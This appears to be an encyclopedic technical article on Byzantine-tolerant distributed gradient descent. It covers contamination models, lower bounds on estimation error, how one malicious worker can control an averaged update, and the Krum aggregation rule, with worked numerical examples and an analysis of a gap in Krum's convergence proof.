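# Byzantine-tolerant gradient descent and the contamination model in distributed machine learning

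## Distributed gradient descent and why one bad worker can ruin it

Byzantine-tolerant gradient descent is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send back wrong or malicious results. The subject took shape in 2017, when Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues pointed out in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* that distributed training systems had largely ignored arbitrary failures. They proposed a rule, Krum, and proved that it withstands a limited number of such failures. Proofs of this kind rest on some version of the contamination model, in which a known share of the machines (or of the data) is honest and an adversary controls the rest.

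### Gradients and the training round

A model has a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write x for the list and d for its length, which for a large language model runs to billions. The loss Q(x) is a single number that measures how badly the model performs on the training data when its parameters are x. The gradient of the loss, ∇Q(x), is a list of d numbers, one for each parameter, and each of them gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows. Taken as a vector, the gradient points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent therefore steps the opposite way, again and again:

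xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · ∇Q(xₜ)

Here t is the step number and γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The process stops at a stationary point, a parameter setting where the gradient is zero.

The loss is an average over all the training data, so computing an exact gradient requires a full pass through the data at every step. Stochastic gradient descent avoids this by estimating the gradient from a random sample, usually a small group of data points called a mini-batch. The standard review *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes the choice between the two as a trade-off between the computation per step and the expected progress per step. A mini-batch gradient is correct on average, but each one has some random error. The gradient noise, σ², is an upper bound on the expected squared distance between the mini-batch gradient and the true gradient.

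In the distributed version, a server holds the parameters and n workers do the computing. One training round goes like this. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to every worker. Each worker i draws a mini-batch from its own share of the data, computes a gradient gᵢ and sends it back. The server turns the n gradients into one vector with an aggregation rule F and updates the model:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · F(g₁, …, gₙ)

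In ordinary training F is the plain average, (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n, because the random errors of independent workers partly cancel when averaged. Pinot and Gupta (2023), in *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning*, cite the textbook result that, for well-behaved losses and workers with the same data, the error left after T rounds is proportional to σ²/(nT), so doubling the number of workers halves it. Any rule that replaces the average should keep as much of this benefit as possible.

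We assume that the server is trustworthy (one can replicate it separately if that is in doubt). We also assume that the rounds are synchronous, so the server can notice when a worker's gradient fails to arrive and use a zero vector in its place.

### What "Byzantine" covers

The term "Byzantine" comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's 1982 paper *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Two years earlier, the same researchers had shown in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that a faulty processor can defeat any traditional three-processor scheme by sending inconsistent information to the others. Engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one fault. The 1982 paper restates the problem as a story in which divisions of the Byzantine army surround an enemy city, and their commanders must agree on a plan while communicating only by messenger. Some of the commanders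 are traitors. Loyal generals follow the algorithm, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". In a note on the paper, Lamport recalls that he first made the generals Albanian, thinking no Albanian would be around to object, until a colleague pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania.

With unsigned messages, the generals' problem has a solution only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal. The problem is hard because a traitor can send "attack" to one colleague and "retreat" to another. The two-thirds requirement does not carry over to the training round above, where each worker sends one vector to one trusted server. Machine learning kept the idea of the traitor, in the form of a Byzantine worker that may send any vector. In the usual formulation, at most f of the n workers are Byzantine, and they know the aggregation rule and the other workers' gradients and can coordinate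 with each other. The next section covers weaker and stronger versions of this adversary.

This definition doesn't depend on motive, so it also covers ordinary faults. Pinot and Gupta list software bugs, hardware errors, poisoned or irrelevant data, and machines hacked by an outsider. A worker with mislabelled data, for example, may compute its gradient correctly and still push the model in the wrong direction.

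Hardware faults are the best documented of these causes in large training runs. The troublesome kind is silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to it, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Ma and colleagues then obtained 15 defective machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service and ran each beside a healthy one, resetting both to the same parameters after every step. On the worst machine, the error in the gradient peaked at about 5% of the gradient's length. This is far milder than sending "anything they wish", but some of the defective machines still produced sudden jumps in the loss during fine-tuning, and in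 some cases these ruined the model.

A fault could be much larger. Computers often store gradients in a 16-bit format in which a few bits hold the exponent. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if exponent bit j flips from 0 to 1, the value grows by a factor of 2 to the power 2ʲ. For the highest exponent bit that factor is 2¹²⁸, so flipping it turns 0.6 into roughly 2 × 10³⁸.

Deliberate attack was long the more hypothetical cause, at least for large models, because a single company owned all the machines. That has begun to change. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that participants trained over ordinary internet links, joining and leaving freely. *Agora* (2026) reports a 40-day run, open to anyone, in which 330 contributor machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model. Nobody vets the participants in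 a run like that. *SENTINEL* (2026), which proposes a defence for decentralized training, identifies poisoned gradients as one way a malicious participant can corrupt the shared update.

### Why the machines do not simply vote

Computer scientists had a remedy for arbitrary faults long before anyone studied such faults in gradient descent. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) describes its general form, which is to run the same program on several machines, send them all the same requests in the same order, and take the majority output. With 2f + 1 machines, the majority output is correct even if f of them fail in arbitrary ways.

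In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), an earlier version of their conference paper, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues describe a dilemma in applying the remedy to training. The machines could agree on a sample of data and all compute the same gradient from it, but then every machine repeats the heavy computation they were supposed to divide. Or they could agree only on the update to apply, but then the other machines cannot check that the proposed update came from real data, and a Byzantine machine may well have proposed it.

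The server also cannot rely on majority voting when the workers have divided the work. Voting requires honest workers to send identical gradients, but workers with different mini-batches send different ones. Pinot and Gupta, who assume that all workers hold the same data, observe that majority voting solves the problem of bad workers when the gradient noise is zero, but not otherwise.

Replication can be made less wasteful, up to a point. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) assigns each gradient computation to several workers and uses an error-correcting code to recover the exact sum. The trained model is then identical to the one that honest workers alone would have produced, which no rule for combining unreplicated gradients can guarantee. The paper also proves that, with any code, recovering the exact sum against f Byzantine workers requires computing each gradient at least 2f +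 1 times on average. With seven workers, two of them Byzantine, that is five times, so the seven machines together do the work of 1.4. With 1,000 workers, 100 of them Byzantine, it is 201 times, and the whole cluster does the work of about five machines. If f is a small constant, the extra computation can be worthwhile, and in the paper's experiments DRACO ran faster than rules based on the geometric median, which require a lot of computation on the server. If f grows in proportion to n, adding machines brings almost no benefit.

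Repetition can take less computation if it only needs to catch hardware faults. A machine can carry out each operation twice and compare the results. Done naively, this doubles the computation, but *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduced the overhead to between 3 and 14%, partly by using moments when the processor would otherwise sit idle and partly by using calculations that large training runs already repeat to save memory. Replication therefore doesn't always require too much computation, but this form protects only against accidental hardware faults, because someone who controls the machine controls both runs, and bad data give the same bad gradient twice.

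### One worker controls any weighted average

So the server receives n different vectors, each computed only once, and has to combine them. Blanchard and colleagues gave a short proof that if the server averages them, or uses any other fixed weighting with nonzero weights, a single bad worker can force the result to be any vector.

Suppose the server computes

F(g₁, …, gₙ) = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ

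with weights λᵢ that are fixed in advance and none of which is zero. Let worker n be Byzantine, and let U be any vector the adversary would like the server to use. The worker sends

gₙ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁) / λₙ

Substituting this into the rule makes the last term, λₙgₙ, equal to U minus the sum of the other workers' contributions. Those contributions cancel, so F = U. The honest workers have no influence on the update, and the adversary can do this in every round.

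This argument holds for any number of honest workers. In a plain average of a thousand workers, λₙ is 1/1000, so the Byzantine worker just sends a vector about a thousand times longer. The argument also holds if the server weights workers by how much data they hold, since this changes only the λs. A weight of zero would remove the Byzantine worker's influence, but the server would have to know which worker is Byzantine.

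The proof lets the adversary see the other gradients before choosing its own, but the attack does not depend heavily on this. If the adversary has to guess the other gradients, the update misses U by the weighted sum of the errors in its guesses, so a rough idea of the honest gradients still gives it rough control. An attacker who only wants to ruin the training run doesn't need to know the honest gradients at all, because it can send a vector large enough to swamp them.

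The argument does not apply to rules whose treatment of a vector depends on where the other vectors lie. Examples are the median and Krum, which selects a single received gradient that has close neighbours. Robust aggregation consists of such rules, which are harder to analyse than an average because they are not linear.

### Seven workers

A small example will serve for comparing them. Seven workers train a model with a single parameter, so each gradient is just a number. The five honest workers send 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. These differ only because of sampling noise, and their mean is 1.02. The gradient is positive, which means that the loss rises with the parameter and the server should lower it. The other two workers are Byzantine. The plain average of all seven then depends on what those two send:

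| Each Byzantine worker sends | Average of all seven | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (the server enters 0) | 0.73 | right direction, step too short |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | right direction, step slightly short |
| 10 | 3.59 | right direction, step 3.5 times too long |
| −2.55 | 0 | no movement |
| −6.05 | −1 | wrong direction |

The last row is an example of the theorem. The honest gradients add up to 5.1, two values of −6.05 bring the total to −7, and dividing by seven gives −1. The server therefore raises the parameter when it should lower it by nearly the same amount. One Byzantine worker could do this by sending −12.1 while the other stayed silent. The attack in the row above is harder to notice and perhaps worse, because training stops as if it had reached a stationary point even though every honest gradient still indicates that the loss can be reduced.

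With one parameter, a sensible rule can easily discard a 10 or a −6.05, because either clearly stands out among the seven numbers. But it cannot distinguish the two Byzantine copies of 0.6 from the identical value sent by an honest worker. Those copies lower the average from 1.02 to 0.90.

A guarantee for an aggregation rule therefore has to cover two quantities. The first is the breakdown point, which is how many Byzantine workers the rule can tolerate before the adversary can move its output arbitrarily far. The primer *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2023) uses it as one of the measures for judging any method. The second is the error that remains when the number of Byzantine workers is below that limit. This error usually cannot be reduced to zero. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove that, for the broad class of robust rules they study, differences among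 the honest workers' data leave an error that further training cannot remove.

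## The contamination model and the error no method can avoid

The error an aggregation rule cannot avoid depends on what the adversary may do. Statisticians have studied this problem as data contamination since the 1960s, and proofs about Byzantine workers borrow their definitions. In every contamination model, a fraction 1 − ε of the data is honest. The models differ in how much the adversary knows when it chooses the rest, and in whether it can also remove honest data.

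The statistical definitions concern data points, but they extend easily to the gradients the server receives. If all workers sample from the same distribution, each honest gradient is a random vector whose mean is the true gradient. In each round, the server must therefore estimate a mean from n vectors, of which a fraction ε is corrupt.

### From Huber's mixture to strong contamination

Peter Huber proposed the weakest version in 1964. Let P be the distribution of the honest data. The server receives independent samples from the mixture

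(1 − ε)P + εQ

where Q is any distribution the adversary likes. One can picture a biased coin toss before each data point, which decides whether the point comes from P or from Q. The adversary may know P, but it has to settle on Q before any data exist, and it can only add bad points to the good ones.

A somewhat stronger adversary can also take honest data away. It replaces P with any distribution P′ whose total variation distance from P is at most ε. This distance is the share of probability that one would have to move in order to turn P into P′. With ε = 0.1, for example, the adversary could cut off the highest tenth of the honest values and put that tenth below all the others. Huber's mixture is a special case, since mixing in a share ε of Q moves at most a share ε of the probability. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational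 Intractability*, call this adversary oblivious, because it fixes the corruption before seeing any sample. (The word has another use. In *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) it denotes a much weaker adversary, who cannot stop the error from going to zero even by corrupting most of the data.)

The strongest adversary in common use is adaptive. It inspects all n honest samples, replaces up to εn of its choice with arbitrary points, and passes the result to the server in any order. Diakonikolas and colleagues put no limit on its computing power. They also proved that it can do whatever an oblivious adversary can. If P and P′ are at distance ε, one can generate pairs of samples, one from each distribution, that differ with probability ε. The adaptive adversary generates a partner for each honest sample and swaps it in wherever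 the two differ, which leaves the server with a sample drawn exactly from P′. The number of swaps is then random, so their definition lets it vary around εn. This model is now usually called strong contamination, and a guarantee against it also covers the weaker versions.

### Whether it helps the adversary to see the data

An adaptive adversary is at least as dangerous as an oblivious one, but Blanc and Valiant (2024) show in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that it is not much more dangerous if one can collect more data. Any algorithm that works on n samples against an oblivious adversary can be protected against the adaptive counterpart by collecting a larger sample and running the algorithm on n points picked from it at random. The adversary can tailor its corruption to the larger sample but cannot know which points the algorithm will use, so it loses most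 of the benefit of having seen the data. In their theorem, the size of the larger sample grows as the fourth power of n and as the square of the logarithm of the number of possible data values.

Some growth in sample size is unavoidable. In one of Blanc and Valiant's examples, samples are drawn uniformly from an unknown subset of N possible values. About √N samples are enough to estimate the subset's size to within a constant factor by counting how often values repeat, as in the birthday problem. This works even if an oblivious adversary suppresses some of the data. An adaptive adversary can delete the repeats, and the task then takes about N samples.

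If the number of possible values is infinite, the equivalence can fail completely. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a class of distributions that is learnable against an oblivious adversary who only adds points, but not against an adaptive one, however much data the learner collects. (Learnable means that with enough data the error falls to a fixed multiple of ε.) Each distribution in the class puts most of its probability on a single uninformative point, a small part evenly on a finite set of numbers, and a far smaller part on a label that identifies the set. The learner only has to wait for a label. An oblivious adversary can add false labels, but it must choose them before the numbers appear, so the learner can test each label against the numbers. An adaptive adversary sees the numbers first, picks a wrong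 set that contains all of them, and adds that set's label. If the sets are so large that no number turns up twice, the true and false labels fit the data equally well.

Lechner and colleagues call this problem "somewhat contrived", and for estimating a mean the version of the adversary matters little. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019), a survey, gives error limits for Gaussian data that hold even under Huber's mixture, and methods that reach the same order of error under strong contamination. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. Testing against an adaptive adversary takes about as many samples as testing against an oblivious one with a slightly different ε.

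### The same choices for workers

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) sets up a distributed version. Each of n workers holds m data points from the same distribution, and a fraction ε = f/n of the workers is Byzantine. As before, the Byzantine workers see everything and can collude, but their identities do not depend on the data. This makes the adversary slightly weaker than under strong contamination, because it can choose its own vectors after seeing everyone else's but cannot remove an honest worker based on its gradient.

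The seven workers from the earlier example show the difference. If the two Byzantine workers had been honest and sent 0.8 and 1.1, the median (the middle value) of all seven would have been 1.0. By sending very low numbers instead, they lower it to 0.9. If the adversary could see all seven honest values before choosing which two workers to control, it would choose those with 1.2 and 1.4 and lower the median to 0.8.

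If an adversary can choose new workers to corrupt in every round after seeing the gradients, each round is a case of strong contamination. A guarantee that treats each round separately can cover this case, but methods that judge workers by their past gradients can't handle it, because those gradients are no evidence of who is Byzantine now.

Even when the same workers are Byzantine in every round, the analysis is not easy if workers keep the same data throughout. The Byzantine vectors can depend on that data, and they influence the parameters at which the honest workers compute their next gradients, so after the first round those gradients are no longer fresh independent samples. Yin and colleagues handle this dependence by proving bounds that hold for all parameter settings at once.

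It is hard to be sure what an attacker knows, but a proof against an adversary who sees everything holds regardless. This assumption may also be less pessimistic than it seems, since Blanc and Valiant interpret their theorem as evidence that keeping a dataset private adds little robustness. That inference is weaker for workers than for data points, because a server with fifty workers cannot recruit several million and then use a random fifty of them.

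Whether the server knows f can also matter. Kamath (2024) notes in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that knowing the corrupt fraction makes little difference in most estimation problems. One exception is when the spread of the honest data is also unknown, because a wide scatter could then come from either the honest data or the adversary. Of the two rules that Yin and colleagues analyse, the median does not use f, while the trimmed mean, which discards a set share of the highest and lowest values, needs an upper bound on ε. The trimmed mean's guarantee gets worse if that bound is too high.

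### Why one half is the limit

Suppose that half the data is corrupt. The honest half has mean 1, and the adversary generates its half from the same distribution, shifted so that the mean is −1. The server receives an equal mixture of the two, but it would receive the same mixture if the honest data had mean −1 and the adversary's data had mean 1. No method can tell these cases apart, even with more data. The means could just as well be 1,000 and −1,000, so the error has no limit.

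Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, use this symmetry to explain why accurate estimation is impossible when ε is at least one half. Above one half, the adversary can produce the same imitation without using all its data. The only ways around this are to let the server give several candidate answers or to provide it with some trusted data.

The breakdown point of a useful rule therefore cannot exceed one half. This bound is limited to useful rules because, as Yin and colleagues remark, a server that always outputs zero is immune to Byzantine workers but learns nothing.

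### The unavoidable error below one half

When ε is below one half, two explanations can still fit the same data, but the distance between them is bounded. The bound depends on what the server may assume about the honest data.

Take Gaussian data (a bell curve) with standard deviation s, and let P₁ and P₂ be two such distributions with slightly different means. Draw the two curves over each other. If the honest distribution is P₁, the adversary adds its points exactly where the curve of P₂ is higher, and fills the gap. If it is P₂, the adversary fills the gap on the other side. Both times the combined data have the same shape, which is the upper outline of the two curves:

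(1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂

The adversary has just enough points for this if the area of the gap, which is the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂, equals ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.1 that is 1/9. If the means are a small distance δ apart, the area is about 0.4·δ/s, so the adversary can hide a difference of δ ≈ 0.28s. The server gets the same data in both cases, so its safest answer is the midpoint, which is wrong by 0.14s either way. For small ε the same calculation gives an error of about 1.25·εs, which is why the limit is described in the literature as "of order εs".

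Huber's adversary is enough to cause this error, which remains with unlimited data and in any number of dimensions. An adversary who can also remove honest points can raise the unavoidable error somewhat, to 0.25s at ε = 0.1. It does this by presenting the server with an equal mixture of P₁ and P₂, which is within ε of both if they are 2ε apart.

The Gaussian assumption lets the server dismiss a distant cluster of points as corrupt, because a Gaussian distribution has so little probability far from its mean. Without any such assumption, no method can bound the error in its estimate of the mean. Suppose an honest distribution may have a fraction ε of its probability in a cluster at distance L from the rest. The adversary can fake such a cluster, and the server cannot know whether to count it. Counting it moves the mean by εL, and L can be arbitrarily large.

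A bound on the variance does limit it. A cluster with a share ε at distance L adds about εL² to the variance, so if the variance is at most s², L can be about s/√ε. The mean then moves by

ε · s/√ε = s√ε

At ε = 0.1, placing a tenth of the mass at distance 3.16s moves the mean by 0.32s. This honest distribution has variance 0.9s², which is within the limit.

If the server takes the midpoint between the estimate that counts the cluster and the one that ignores it, the error is 0.16s. The adversary can roughly double this error with a symmetrical arrangement, in which 80% of the data lie at zero, 10% at 3.18s and 10% at −3.18s. Either the right-hand tenth is honest and the left-hand tenth is corrupt, or the reverse. In both cases the honest data have variance s², and their mean lies 0.35s to one side of zero. The server's best answer is zero, which is off by 0.35s, because any other answer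 is further off in one of the two cases.

Repeating the two calculations for other values of ε gives the following table. It lists the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve for a single coordinate against Huber's adversary, with unlimited data.

| Corrupt fraction ε | Gaussian data | Only the variance is bounded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013s | 0.10s |
| 0.1 | 0.14s | 0.35s |
| 0.25 | 0.43s | 0.71s |
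| 0.4 | 0.97s | 1.41s |
| 0.49 | 2.06s | 4.95s |

Reducing the corrupt fraction from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the error by a factor of 11 for Gaussian data, but only by a factor of 3.5 when only the variance is known. The errors in both columns grow without limit as ε approaches one half. Under the intermediate assumption that the honest distribution has tails about as thin as a Gaussian's but may otherwise have any shape, Diakonikolas and Kane put the unavoidable error at order εs√log(1/ε).

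### Corrupt points and corrupt workers

A worker usually holds many data points. An adversary corrupting a tenth of the workers is very different from one corrupting a tenth of the points, even though the total number of bad points can be the same.

Suppose first that a tenth of the points on every worker are bad, perhaps because all the workers collect data from the same poisoned source. Then no worker is fully honest, and the argument of the previous section applies to individual points rather than to workers. For Gaussian data, the error stays of order εs no matter how many points each worker holds.

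Now suppose that all the bad points are on a tenth of the workers. Each of the other workers has m clean points and can report their average, which has standard deviation s/√m. Honest reports therefore lie much closer together than single points do, so the adversary has less scatter to hide a false mean in. Replacing s by s/√m in the Gaussian calculation gives an unavoidable bias of order εs/√m. With ε = 0.1 and m = 100, the bias is 0.014s instead of 0.14s.

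Qiao and Valiant worked this out for data with a finite number of possible values, and called the setting untrusted batches. Their motivating example is a phone keyboard that learns to correct typing errors. Millions of people each type too little to learn from separately, and a small share of the accounts may belong to people who want to embarrass the company. A server that pools all the typing without tracking who typed what is left with an error of order ε, but one that keeps each person's data together can reduce the error to order ε/√m.

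Suppose, for example, that ε = 0.1 and each honest user reports one flip of the same coin. According to Qiao and Valiant's lower bound, the adversary can make a coin that lands heads 46.5% of the time indistinguishable from one that lands heads 53.5% of the time, even with infinitely many users. When each user reports 100 flips, the adversary can use the same construction to hide only a tenth of that difference, between 49.65% and 50.35%. The number of heads in m flips of a nearly fair coin has a standard deviation of about √m/2, while a change of δ in the probability of heads shifts the expected number by δm. The ratio of the shift to the standard deviation is about 2δ√m, so the change becomes easier to detect as m grows.

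They also found an algorithm that achieves an error of order ε/√m when ε is below 1/900. Its running time is exponential in the number of possible values, so it is more useful as proof that this error is achievable than as a practical method.

Larger batches do not remove differences between honest users. People with wider fingers, for example, make different typing errors. Qiao and Valiant prove that if each honest user's distribution may be at distance η from the one the server wants to learn, an error of order η + ε/√m is unavoidable. Only the second term shrinks as the batches grow.

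In stochastic gradient descent, the size of the mini-batch takes the place of m within a single round.

### A lower bound for distributed training

Finding a mean is a training problem. If the loss is the average squared distance between the parameters x and the data points, the x that minimizes it is the mean of the data. A limit on estimating means therefore also applies to any training method meant to handle such losses.

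Yin and colleagues used this to prove a lower bound for n workers with m points each. If the data are Gaussian with standard deviation s in every direction, then with constant probability every method has an error of at least order

s · ( ε/√m + √(d/(nm)) )

The term ε/√m is the bias from the Byzantine workers. The proof treats all the data on one worker as a single point with md coordinates. In that larger space, a difference of δ between two means becomes a distance of δ√m, because the difference appears once for each of the m data points. The filling argument for two Gaussian curves then applies as before, and the largest difference the adversary can hide is of order εs/√m.

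The term √(d/(nm)) is the ordinary sampling error from estimating d coordinates with nm points, and it would be present even if every worker were honest.

In the proof, each worker is Byzantine with probability ε, independently of the others, whereas the original setting fixes the number of Byzantine workers. Yin and colleagues believe the result also holds when the number is fixed. The bound holds even if the workers send the server all their raw data, so it does not result from summarizing the data in gradients.

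Suppose 1,000 workers hold 100 points each, a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, and the model has one parameter. Ignoring constant factors, the bias term is 0.01s and the sampling term is about 0.003s. Using ten times as many workers reduces the sampling term to 0.001s but leaves the bias term unchanged. Halving the bias requires either four times as much data per worker or half the Byzantine share.

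The two terms are equal when d = ε²n, or ten parameters in this example. For any larger model, ordinary sampling error is the bigger part of the bound. Byzantine workers can still matter for large models, because the bound describes the best conceivable method. Diakonikolas and Kane cite cases in which two common extensions of the median to many coordinates let the adversary cause an error of order εs√d, which grows with the size of the model.

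## Krum: choosing the gradient closest to its neighbours

A weighted average fails because a Byzantine vector keeps its full weight however far it lies from the others. One obvious remedy is for the server to output the single received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues considered this rule before they arrived at Krum, and found that it tolerates one Byzantine worker but not two.

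The rule is weak because the total squared distance from any point v to the n received vectors equals n times the squared distance from v to their average, plus a constant that doesn't depend on v. The rule therefore picks the vector nearest to the average, and the adversary can move the average anywhere. One colluder sends a vector at the place the adversary wants, and the other sends a decoy far enough away to move the average there.

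In the example with seven workers, the honest gradients add up to 5.1. Suppose one Byzantine worker sends −11.1 and the other sends −1. The seven numbers then add up to −7, and their average is −1. This equals the second Byzantine worker's number, so the server outputs −1. If the two workers send −6,005.1 and −1,000 instead, the server outputs −1,000.

A lone Byzantine worker would have to use the same vector both to shift the overall average and to be the closest to it. If its vector lies at distance D from the honest average, it moves the overall average only D/n towards itself. The server selects it only if D is at most n/(n − 2) times the distance from the honest average to the nearest honest vector. For seven workers, that factor is 1.4.

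### Scoring each vector by its nearest neighbours

The decoy works because its distance enters every vector's total. The server could avoid this by examining every possible group of n − f vectors and using the most tightly packed one, but with 50 workers, ten of them Byzantine, there are about ten billion such groups. Krum achieves something similar cheaply by letting each vector disregard the vectors farthest from it. (Its inventors named it after a Bulgarian khan of the early ninth century who attacked the Byzantine Empire.) In each round the server does the following:

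1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of received vectors.
2. For each vector, it finds the n − f − 2 nearest others and adds up their squared distances. The sum is the vector's score.
3. It outputs the vector with the lowest score. If several tie, it takes the one from the lowest-numbered worker.

Krum scores each vector by its distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. It therefore disregards f + 1 of the n − 1 other vectors, one more than the number of Byzantine workers, and the proof depends on leaving out that extra vector. Krum also requires n > 2f + 2, which ensures that at least one of any vector's nearest neighbours is honest.

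With n = 7 and f = 2, each score is a sum over three neighbours. The table gives the scores for two attacks.

| Vector | Score if the Byzantine workers send 10 and 10 | Score if they send 1.4 and 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 | **0.17** | 0.12 |
| 1.4 (honest) | 0.45 | **0.04** |
| each Byzantine vector | 151.4 | **0.04** |

Krum outputs 1.2 against the two 10s. Each 10 has the other as a neighbour at distance zero, but its score counts three neighbours, and the remaining two are honest and far away. The decoy attack fails for the same reason. The −1 that beat the earlier rule now scores about 10, and Krum again outputs 1.2.

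When the two colluders both send 1.4, Krum outputs 1.4, 37% above the honest mean of 1.02. The colluders have an advantage because they are at zero distance from each other and from the honest 1.4, whereas sampling noise keeps honest vectors apart. The plain average of these seven numbers is 1.13, so Krum does worse here than the rule it replaces. But the colluders can't push the output much further in this example, because identical copies of any value above 1.4 would score worse than the honest 1.4.

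Computing the distances takes most of Krum's running time. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of gradients, or 1,225 for 50 workers, and each distance involves d coordinates. The running time therefore grows as n²d, compared with nd for a plain average.

### The original resilience condition

To say what a rule like this guarantees, Blanchard and colleagues introduced a condition that they call (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Their α is an angle, written θ here because α has another meaning in this subject. Let g be the true gradient, F the output of the aggregation rule, and E the average over the honest workers' random mini-batches. Whatever the f Byzantine workers send, the rule must satisfy

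⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin θ) · ‖g‖² > 0

for some angle θ below 90 degrees. The left-hand side is the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. The condition holds whenever the average output lies within a distance r of g and r is smaller than the length of g. In that case sin θ = r/‖g‖. If r is half the length of the gradient, for example, θ is 30 degrees, and the average output has a component along g at least half as long as g itself.

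A rule could meet this requirement and still be useless if its output is right on average but varies greatly from round to round. The second part of the definition therefore limits the second, third and fourth moments of the output's length, where the r-th moment is the average of the r-th power. Each must stay below a combination of an honest gradient's moments of the same total order. Classical convergence proofs for stochastic gradient descent rely on moment bounds of this kind, which this condition extends to the robust rule.

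Their theorem about Krum says that if n > 2f + 2 and

η · σ < ‖g‖, where η² = 2 · ( n − f + [ f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ] / (n − 2f − 2) )

then Krum satisfies both parts, with sin θ = ησ/‖g‖. Here σ² is the gradient noise summed over all coordinates, as in the restatement by *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021). The original has σ√d in its place, because its σ refers to a single coordinate.

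### Why a winning Byzantine vector lies near honest ones

The proof bounds the distance between the winning vector and the average of its honest neighbours. This is easy if the winner is honest, because two independent honest gradients have an expected squared distance of at most 2σ², and a worker's neighbours are closer to it than honest vectors generally are. Which honest worker wins depends on the data, so the proof sums this bound over all n − f of them, which gives 2(n − f)σ².

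The case where Krum selects a Byzantine gradient is harder to handle, because the adversary may have placed that gradient anywhere. But Krum selects the gradient with the lowest score, so the Byzantine gradient's score is no higher than any honest worker's. In an honest worker's score, at most n − f − 2 terms are squared distances to honest neighbours, each with an expected value of at most 2σ².

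The other terms, at most f of them, are distances to Byzantine neighbours. The honest worker disregards f + 1 vectors, and only f can be Byzantine, so at least one of them is honest. Every neighbour is at least as close as that one, so the distance to a Byzantine neighbour is never larger than the distance between some two honest gradients. Because the disregarded honest vector could be any of the n − f − 1 other honest vectors, the proof adds up the squared distances to all of them.

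For seven workers, the honest neighbours contribute at most 3 · 2σ² = 6σ² to the score, and the Byzantine ones at most 2 · 4 · 2σ² = 16σ². A Byzantine winner's expected score is therefore at most 22σ². It has at least one honest neighbour, so its expected squared distance to the average of its honest neighbours is also at most 22σ². The proof counts this bound once for each of the two Byzantine workers and adds 10σ² for the case of an honest winner, which gives 54σ². Hence η = √54, or about 7.35.

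| Workers n | Byzantine workers f | Required ratio of gradient to noise, η |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 7.35 |
| 50 | 10 | 19.6 |
| 500 | 100 | 167 |

This requirement is demanding. With seven workers, the true gradient must be more than seven times as long as the typical error of one worker's gradient. The five honest numbers in the example have a mean of 1.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.30. Taking these as the true values gives a ratio of 3.4, so the theorem does not apply. Larger mini-batches help because σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Batches about five times as large would be enough here.

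Adding workers makes the requirement stricter. Going from 50 workers to 500 at the same corrupt fraction raises η by a factor of 8.5, so each worker needs a mini-batch about 72 times as large to compensate. With averaging, by contrast, the error shrinks as honest workers join. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a better proof could reduce η.

### A gap in the proof

The argument bounds the distance from the selected gradient to the average of its honest neighbours, while the theorem concerns the distance to g. The paper connects the two in one line, by observing that every honest gradient has mean g. That would be enough if the neighbours were fixed in advance, but they are selected by their values, and gradients selected this way need not have mean g.

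In the attack with two copies of 1.4, if one of the Byzantine copies wins, its honest neighbours are 1.4 and 1.2. Their average is 1.3, while the mean of all honest workers is 1.02. If an adversary copies the highest honest value in every round, the copies' honest neighbours will always come from the upper end, and their average will exceed g over any number of rounds.

This step seems to have received no published comment. NIPS (2017) made three reviewers' reports on the paper public. One reviewer praised the "rigorous theoretical argumentations", and another wrote "I did not verify the analysis". A later proof for an extension of Krum, discussed below, repeats the step.

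The theorem needs only a small correction, an added bound on the distance between g and the average of the honest neighbours. There are at least n − 2f − 2 such neighbours, so the expected square of this distance is at most σ²(n − f)/(n − 2f − 2), however the adversary influences the choice. The bound is 5σ² for seven workers, so adding √5 to √54 raises the required ratio from 7.35 to about 9.6. For 50 workers, the correction raises it from 19.6 to 20.8.

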